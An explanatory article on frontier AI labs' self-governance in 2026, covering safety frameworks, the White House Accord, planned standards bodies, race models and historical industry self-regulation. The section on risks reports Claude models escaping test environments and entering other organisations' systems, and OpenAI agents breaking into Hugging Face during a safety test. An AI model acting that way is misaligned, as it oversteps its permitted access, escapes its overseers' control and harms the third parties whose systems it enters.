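# Self-governance by frontier AI labs: cooperation on safety and alignment, and its conflicts with regulators

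## What does self-governance by AI labs mean?

Self-governance in artificial intelligence (AI) means safety rules that the companies building the most capable systems set for themselves, alone or together, without being legally required to. These rules typically cover how a company tests and secures a new model, and when it holds the model back. American laws on these matters mostly require disclosure, so much still depends on the companies' own rules. Self-governance became an open political dispute in autumn 2026, when several company leaders called for the industry to slow down and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) quotes one critic, US Senator Bernie Sanders, who asked for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

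### The companies and the risks

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, the best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that Chinese developers generally trail the Americans by six to twelve months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

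The boundary of this group is unclear, which matters because a rule for "frontier" models binds only the companies that count as frontier. When Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a joint standards body in 2026, they expected to leave Meta and many developers of openly downloadable models out of the first round of assessments, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

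Most of the rules address either misuse or loss of control. Misuse means using a model to do serious harm that would otherwise take rare expertise, such as breaking into computer networks or building a biological weapon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, as proof that frontier models already endanger cybersecurity, and thought that biological risks might soon follow. Companies defend against misuse in layers. The safeguards Anthropic planned in 2024 included checks on who gets access, programs that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring for threats, and a procedure for quickly blocking any trick that gets past the other safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). A company must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, because a thief who copied them could run the model without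 those safeguards.

Loss of control starts from a fault in the system itself. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. A misaligned system pursues something else, and people fear it could do so too capably for anyone to correct or stop it. No incident on that scale is on record, but smaller ones have occurred. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. During a safety test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code.

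It is debatable how much such cases reveal about alignment. In a list of complaints that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin says Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and later walked the letter back. A better-sealed test environment would address a badly configured test, but the company would have to change how it trains a misaligned model.

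The risks also differ in timing. Outsiders can misuse a model only once they have access to it, so rules about release and theft are the main protection against misuse. A misaligned model can do damage earlier, during training or while the company uses it internally, and people outside the company may never hear of it. One answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a lab. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.

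### A ladder of five arrangements

Rules about these risks can come from a single company, a legislature, or somewhere in between. The five arrangements below vary in outside accountability, from a company that answers only to itself to one that answers to a court.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic writes the policy and can change it. The first version took effect in September 2023, and the ninth, version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), in July 2026. Anthropic's staff also do most of the checking. Since April 2026, however, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose its directors, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

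Under self-governance, a company that breaks its own rule also reports the breach, decides how serious it was and can change the rule. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy's three-month interval allowed, and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. The disclosure was voluntary and candid, and the lapse was small, but the same procedure would apply to a large one.

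Several companies can sign the same voluntary commitment, a public promise about safety that no law enforces. The current example is the White House Accord, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company that signed is to check its own controls through an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text names no auditors and sets no detailed standard for what they must test. The accord also provides for no penalties and no supervising agency.

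Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the document "morally binding". A breach would therefore mainly harm a company's reputation. In some cases it might also have legal consequences, because American consumer law forbids deceptive business practices, and a company that advertised an audit and then skipped it could be accused of deception.

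Some joint statements are less demanding. The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles convened in September, and Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced them on 4 December. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop them, but the principles do not prescribe any system of regulation, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

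In one form of self-governance, an **industry body** that the companies fund or control drafts the rules. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already does joint safety work. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, and its planners have discussed whether it should run tests itself. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no account of its enforcement powers. A private body can usually publicise a violation or expel the violator, but expulsion matters only if customers, insurers or governments care about membership.

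Self-governance can mean regulation by an industry body under government supervision. A body that writes and enforces rules for its industry's members, often under a government agency, is called a self-regulatory organisation. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

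In AI this arrangement remains a proposal. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-backed body to test the most powerful systems before release, either as a public-private partnership or as a self-regulatory organisation. The three companies behind SAFA at first wanted federal oversight for it too. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so the current plan copies FINRA's structure without a federal agency overseeing it. Amodei has suggested a variant in which the government authorises and inspects private evaluators, and can block a model that their tests show to be too dangerous.

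**Binding law.** California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The legislature wrote these requirements, and the state's attorney general enforces them and can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also focus on disclosure and incident reports.

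Such laws leave much self-governance in place, since the company still decides what its framework contains and which of its promises can be enforced. Calvin complains that Anthropic keeps a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. Amodei supported the disclosure laws but argued in June 2026 that they are no longer enough. He wants rules closer to those for aviation safety, with mandatory outside tests and government power to block or reverse a release.

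A company can be involved in several levels of governance at once. At the end of 2026, Anthropic had its own policy, had signed the Accord, had duties under state law, and was helping to plan SAFA.

### Research, standards and limits on development

The word "cooperation" covers three activities that differ in what each company gives up. Public statements often don't distinguish between them. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in support of industry-wide collaboration, saying that companies should coordinate and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". That could mean support for shared tests or for a joint slowdown.

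Cooperation on safety research means that labs share methods and findings, such as how to test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, or which new tricks get past a model's safeguards. It includes cross-evaluation, in which one lab tests another's model for safety faults. The labs don't commit to building anything differently. Two companies can do useful work together even if no others take part, and their main risk is revealing commercial secrets along with the safety findings.

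Common safety standards require more of companies, which must agree on what counts as a safe enough model or an adequate incident report and then hold their own products to it. Each company still chooses what to build and when. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and wrote that the real dispute is over who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect. His worry is a form of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also resisted industry-wide coordination on standards, arguing that each company should answer for its own products. Days later he signed the Accord. Its text, as printed in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, makes "every company" responsible for "developing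 its own technology safely", but also has the signatories meet regularly to develop standards.

Agreements to limit development are the most far-reaching form of cooperation. They are meant to pace development, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. A company can also pace itself without an agreement. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed on that delay together, it would have been an agreement between competitors to hold back a product. Antitrust law (the American term for competition law) forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. A joint limit also depends on the companies outside it in a way that shared research does not,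 because a rival that keeps going gains ground on everyone who stopped.

A safety standard can become a limit on AI development if its tests are hard enough to pass. Suppose the labs agreed to train no new model until its predecessor had passed a certain alignment test. The rule would be an ordinary safety standard if every model passed, but it would halt the training of new models if none could. Amodei's outline for legislation includes both standards and limits, with risk assessments and audits alongside "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to develop more capable AI models.

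### Timeline

- July 2023: Seven companies give the White House voluntary safety commitments; four of them found the Frontier Model Forum.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- July 2026: Hassabis proposes a US standards body for frontier AI.
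- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace of development; Altman, Musk and Hassabis voice support.
- 24 September 2026: The press reports the plan for SAFA.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six company leaders sign the White House Accord.
- November 2026: Anthropic delays training its next frontier model and proposes principles for federal law.
- 4 December 2026: The Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles.

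## Should AI companies be trusted to set their own safety rules?

Few of the people who run the labs now say that self-governance is enough. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that Mowshowitz quoted as settling the matter. The dispute is over how far the public can rely on company rules on matters that no law covers. Supporters of self-governance argue that the labs know the technology best and can change their rules faster than a legislature can. They also argue that the labs can cooperate to end a race in which each skimps on safety because the others might.

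### Knowledge and speed

To judge how dangerous a model is, a regulator needs to know what data its developer used, how the training worked and what the safety tests found. Much of that is a trade secret, and some exists only as staff know-how, as Thomas argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). Government pay scales and hiring rules also make it hard to recruit people who could interpret the information if the labs handed it over.

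But knowing a product well doesn't give a company a reason to act on what it knows, and the labs know less than this argument assumes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield at OpenAI, pointed out that neural networks are hard to interpret even for people who understand the technical details. A developer can therefore be sincerely overconfident and spend too little on safety. The incidents of 2026, in which models escaped test environments their own developers had set up, fit that description.

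Supporters can answer that insiders with imperfect knowledge still know more than anyone else. That is a good reason to involve lab staff in drafting safety tests, and Thomas would lend lab researchers to the committees that write audit rules. But it is a much weaker reason to let a lab decide whether its own model has passed. It is also hard for outsiders to get this knowledge. Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

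The argument that legislation moves too slowly is harder to dismiss. Thomas notes that rules designed for OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for its successor, GPT-4, and a legislature rarely revises its rules that often. The law professor Aram Gavoor argues in *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026) that credible self-regulation can make economic sense for the firms. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, takes up his argument and adds that regulation has usually come long after the invention it governs. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), uses similar history to argue for regulation. Congress set up the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, five years after the stock market crash that showed the need for it.

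A company that can tighten a safety rule in a week can loosen it just as quickly. Anthropic doubled its testing interval after missing a deadline, and Thomas reports that it later dropped a safety guarantee for new models because, in its words, competitors were "blazing ahead". Rules can also change quickly when a regulator has the power to overrule the companies. When FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, makes a minor rule change, the change takes effect on publication and the Securities and Exchange Commission has 60 days to reverse it. An AI regulator could go further and let companies tighten a rule immediately but loosen it only with outside consent.

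### The race between labs

The argument about racing is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

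If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the top of the range of capabilities, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80% risk. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises the two teams' safety level to 1 and eliminates the risk.

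*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites this result to argue that labs that work together will be less hostile and therefore safer. That may be optimistic where the hostility comes from the size of the commercial prize, which joint testing doesn't change. In the same model, the risk at full enmity rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. On this reasoning, labs should share safety methods but not reveal how far their capabilities have advanced.

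Askell and colleagues applied the argument to companies. Drug makers also profit from being first, but they don't race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for failures. Those pressures are weaker in AI because customers can't easily tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and much of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers.

In the simplest version of the race, two labs each choose to be careful or to rush. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units, with Lab A's listed first.

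| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 3 for being careful too and 4 for rushing. If Lab B rushes, Lab A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for rushing. Either way, Lab A gets 1 more by rushing. Lab B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

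Trust alone doesn't give a lab enough reason to be careful. If Lab A believes that Lab B will be careful with probability t, then Lab A's expected payoff is 3t + (1 − t), or 1 + 2t, from being careful and 4t + 2(1 − t), or 2 + 2t, from rushing. Rushing is therefore better by 1 whatever the value of t. Trust can matter if something reduces the payoff from rushing alone. For example, if fear of a public backlash cut that payoff from 4 to 2.5, Lab A would do better to be careful whenever it thought Lab B was more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

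A penalty works more directly. If an inspector catches a rushing lab with probability p and the lab incurs a penalty F, the two expected payoffs for rushing fall to 4 − pF and 2 − pF. Care is then the better choice either way if pF is greater than 1. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 2. With a 10% chance, it has to exceed 10, which is two and a half times the payoff from rushing alone. An industry body that can only expel members would struggle to impose a penalty that large.

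A reward for care can also deter rushing. If careful labs gain an extra r in talent and customers, their payoffs rise to 3 + r and 1 + r, and rushing no longer gives the higher payoff once r exceeds 1. With both a penalty and a reward, the condition is pF + r > 1. A reward of 0.6 and an expected penalty of 0.5 would be enough together, though neither is enough alone.

Labs also face this choice repeatedly, which gives voluntary cooperation its best chance. Suppose each lab promises to be careful until the other rushes, and to rush in every round after that. A lab that breaks the deal gains 1 immediately and then loses 1 in each later round, so the deal can hold without an inspector if both labs expect more than one further round on average and each can see what the other did. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, since a lab that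 had pulled far ahead would have little reason to fear retaliation.

The real race may not have these payoffs. Askell and colleagues concede that companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If being first is worth little in AI, a company that rushes alone gains little, and the dilemma weakens. But the labs' leaders act as if being first matters, and companies can start racing because they believe it does, even if they are wrong.

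### What the two-lab game leaves out

The table leaves out labs outside the agreement. Suppose a third lab rushes and takes so much of the market that each of the other two gets only 1.5 when both are careful, while their other payoffs stay the same. They would still get 2 each if both rushed, so they would have good reason to abandon the agreement.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a more detailed race among three labs, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months to get there, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research spending lengthens the race to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. If one lab follows the rule alone, its rivals slow down only partly and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan took the 18 months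 and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the results illustrate how a race works and are not forecasts. They are still relevant to the White House Accord, which requires audits but does not limit speed. In the model, each lab gains as much from speeding up after such an accord as before it.

The payoff table also leaves out the public. Price-fixing has the same structure, with "charge a high price" in place of "careful" and "undercut" in place of "rush", and customers benefit when that agreement collapses. The game can therefore show that rival labs have a common interest, but not that the public shares it. Even if the labs cooperate on safety, they may settle on a level of care that suits them and leaves everyone else exposed. Gan's common rule has this limitation, since it maximises the labs' joint payoff and counts neither harm to outsiders nor the benefits that customers lose by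 waiting.

The game also assumes that everyone can tell whether a lab is being careful. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that care comes in degrees, that a company can fall short without meaning to, and that rivals may not know whether it has kept an agreement. False alarms also weaken the incentive to be careful. If an inspector catches a careless lab with probability p and wrongly penalizes a careful one with probability q, the penalty F deters carelessness only when (p − q)F > 1. With a 30% chance of catching a careless lab and no false alarms, a penalty of 3.4 is enough. If the chance of a false alarm rises to 20%, the penalty has to exceed 10. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even the more safety-minded labs would find hard to game if they wanted to.

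### Amodei's "race to the top"

In the terms of this game, Amodei's theory of how a single company can improve the whole industry is a claim that r is large. He argues that a lab that adopts a responsible practice attracts staff and customers, and that its rivals copy the practice to win them back. For example, when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a practice X, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it needs no central direction.

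If he is right, the labs can escape the dilemma without an inspector or an agreement. The recruiting advantage does not have to last. Once every lab has adopted X, it no longer helps any of them recruit, but a lab that dropped it would still lose staff to the others.

The evidence is thin, however. Amodei doesn't say which practices spread this way or how much they cost the companies that adopted them. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but suspects that some candidates cite X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of X's importance. Job candidates can also see a published safety policy, but most can't see how thoroughly a lab tested the model it is using internally, so the job market rewards labs for a reputation for care, which may be easier to acquire than actually being careful.

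A more basic objection is that leading the field also speeds it up. Amodei admits that a company at the front does more to raise other companies' standards but also makes them move faster. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz uses this concession to argue that, if the best current practices are still badly inadequate, spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence, especially when a company could spread them from second place.

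*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives this objection modest support. In the experiment, paired volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. People were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and there was statistically weak evidence that falling behind had the same effect. The researchers found these patterns only after both of their preregistered hypotheses had failed, and volunteers in a game may not behave like AI companies. If labs react this way, a careful leader that keeps extending its lead could make its rivals less careful.

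Amodei doesn't offer the race to the top as a substitute for legislation. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he wrote in November 2026 that only law can ensure every company complies.

### Conflict of interest and missing sanctions

The people who decide whether a lab's model is safe enough to release work for a company that loses money by waiting. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer-protection and competition agency) from 2021 to 2025, compares the AI companies to Meta. She says that Meta began setting up oversight of its own conduct around 2018, mainly, in her view, to keep the government away, and that jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. One company's history can't establish how others will behave, and other dangerous industries have mixed records. But Gavoor,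 who supports self-regulation, describes a similar motive, saying in City Journal that companies adopt voluntary rules partly "to stave off federal or state intervention".

Companies can reduce the conflict by giving outsiders a role, as Anthropic has done with its trustees and embedded evaluators. How much this helps depends on who chooses the outsiders and whether they can stop a release. Under the White House Accord, each lab picks its own auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing. But letting labs choose also gives an auditor who wants to keep a client a reason to be lenient.

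According to the same analysis, the Federal Trade Commission could punish a lab for breaking a public promise, which answers the complaint that voluntary promises carry no sanctions. But the expected penalty may be small, because it is hard to prove that a lab broke a promise of "robust internal controls," and a lab can withdraw a voluntary promise before it becomes inconvenient.

Khan points out that product liability, negligence and consumer-protection law already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let such cases go forward. These laws give labs a reason to avoid ordinary harms, but they are much weaker against a catastrophe because a company can't pay more than it owns. Thomas expects labs to discount the worst risks for that reason. In the game, this limit caps F for catastrophes, where the public would want it highest. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust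 in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, calls voluntary commitments a start and asks for enforceable standards and independent oversight.

### Smaller developers and regulatory capture

Safety rules usually have fixed costs. A $5 million testing programme would hardly matter to a company that spends billions on computing, but it could bankrupt a start-up with ten employees. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own machine. Its developer can't monitor that use or withdraw the model after release, so a rule that requires either would exclude open-weight developers whatever their budget.

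Regulatory capture could occur in AI if the leading companies help write rules that they can afford to follow and their challengers can't. In Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the consultant Eric Miller accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, comparing his proposals to letting the makers of branded drugs design the approval process for cheap generic copies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, also called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He particularly objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models require, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

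Miller and Sacks are criticizing a plan for binding law, so their charge is not an argument for leaving the rules to the labs. Companies that write the rules themselves have even less need to persuade a regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture happens because a concentrated industry has more resources, and more at stake in each rule, than the scattered public does. Rapid innovation and secret technical knowledge, both present in AI, make this imbalance worse.

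Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so the cost of compliance would not deter anyone who could otherwise compete. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors.

Thomas's reply works only for rules that apply at the frontier. A threshold near 10²⁷ operations would affect a handful of rich companies, while one at 10²⁵ would also reach developers who might be unable to bear the costs. But a high threshold could miss smaller models that users can download and strip of their safeguards, a risk safety advocates have long warned about. A proposal's threshold and exemptions are better evidence of regulatory capture than its author's motives, because Amodei's company could profit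 from a rule that the public also needs.

### Who may decide how much risk to accept?

Even a lab with perfect knowledge and no conflict of interest would be deciding how much danger other people should live with, and nobody elected it to do so. The policy group Fathom, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, calls this a democratic deficit, because the acceptable level of risk is a question of values, which technical expertise can't settle. Altman made such a judgement when he said, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Many people might agree with him, but his position at OpenAI gives him no authority to decide for them.

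Public opinion offers little support for letting the labs set their own safety rules. Thomas cites a figure that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

The labs' best argument is that someone has to decide before Congress does. A company with a finished model must release it or hold it back, and a published rule for that choice is better than none. This justifies company rules as a stopgap, and even people close to the industry don't claim much more. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), whose co-author Clark works at Anthropic, accepts that legislatures lack the necessary expertise but argues that relying too heavily on self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to democratic demands.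 It proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, so that specialists do the technical work without answering only to the industry. A self-regulatory organisation under a public agency would address the same problem, but the current plan for SAFA includes no such agency.

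## What happened when other dangerous industries regulated themselves?

American nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers have policed themselves for decades, with very different results. Stockbroking puts only people's savings at risk, but its self-regulatory body, FINRA, is the one the AI companies want to copy.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for stricter federal standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its board consists of utility executives, so in principle it has the same conflict of interest that critics see in AI self-regulation.

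INPO's inspections are nevertheless demanding. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. It found that teams of about 20 people spent two weeks at each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years, and several more weeks preparing and writing up. About a third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers from other utilities who joined for that one visit. INPO matched industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise that affects government inspectors.

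INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president revealed the grades in private to the chief executives of all 26 utilities. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. The utilities' mutual insurer could also see the grades and charged highly rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes suspension of membership as a last resort that had never been needed.

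The case that established INPO's authority also shows how much INPO depended on the government. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy them, and peer pressure alone had not fixed the plant by the time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered it to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

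INPO reports large improvements. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen by a factor of seven. But it is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every operator had joined, so there were no non-members to compare against, and the NRC had tightened its own rules after the accident. Utilities also had a financial reason to improve, because they earn more from a plant that rarely stops.

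Critics object most to INPO's secrecy. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC issued no public notice of a potential hazard because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports that a watchdog group later compared INPO's confidential reports with the NRC's public ones and found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed.

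Two sets of inspectors could still miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found extensive corrosion on the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a radioactive release. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island, and noted that the NRC had let the plant delay the shutdown needed for an inspection.

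### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

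The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices but no targets. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could decide by how much. They also assessed their own progress each year. In the late 1990s, one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for persistent violations but had never done so by then.

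King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports required by federal law. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, counting a pound of the most toxic substances 5,000 times as much as a pound of the least toxic. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and industry.

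The companies that joined the programme started out dirtier than their sectors' average and improved no faster than companies outside it. In the main models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. That check depends on the few companies that joined late or left early. The study is therefore good evidence that membership didn't help, but weak evidence that it did harm. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, so the programme would have looked like a success if the researchers hadn't compared members with non-members.

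A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). One method put the reduction from membership at about three accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. Another put it at only 0.66, which would be about 15% from the same starting point. One plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an accident injures a company's own workers and damages its own equipment, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, their voluntary rules will work better against the theft of a model than against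 harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

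*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), an earlier version of the accident study, suggests that the rest of the industry may have caught up with members on workplace safety, leaving little for certification to improve. This can't easily explain the result for emissions, where members had been doing worse. A more likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, so a company could pass by having a sound procedure for reducing waste, even if its waste fell little. The White House Accord's audits carry a similar risk because they also examine internal controls.

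### Stockbrokers

FINRA has legal powers that INPO and the chemical association lacked. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1939 under a law Congress passed in 1938. In 2007, NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, according to InvestmentNews. Under *15 USC 78s*, the SEC decides whether an association can register. After publishing an application, it has 90 days to grant it or open proceedings on whether to refuse it.

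Federal law requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion generally puts a broker out of business. Anyone FINRA fines or bans can appeal to the SEC and, if that fails, to a federal court. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, or revoke FINRA's registration if it fails to enforce them.

Even so, its record is mixed. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, some of whom had coordinated their price quotes at investors' expense. The SEC found that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD, which was supposed to regulate them. As a public agency with the power to investigate, the SEC exposed this regulatory capture inside a self-regulatory organisation and forced changes.

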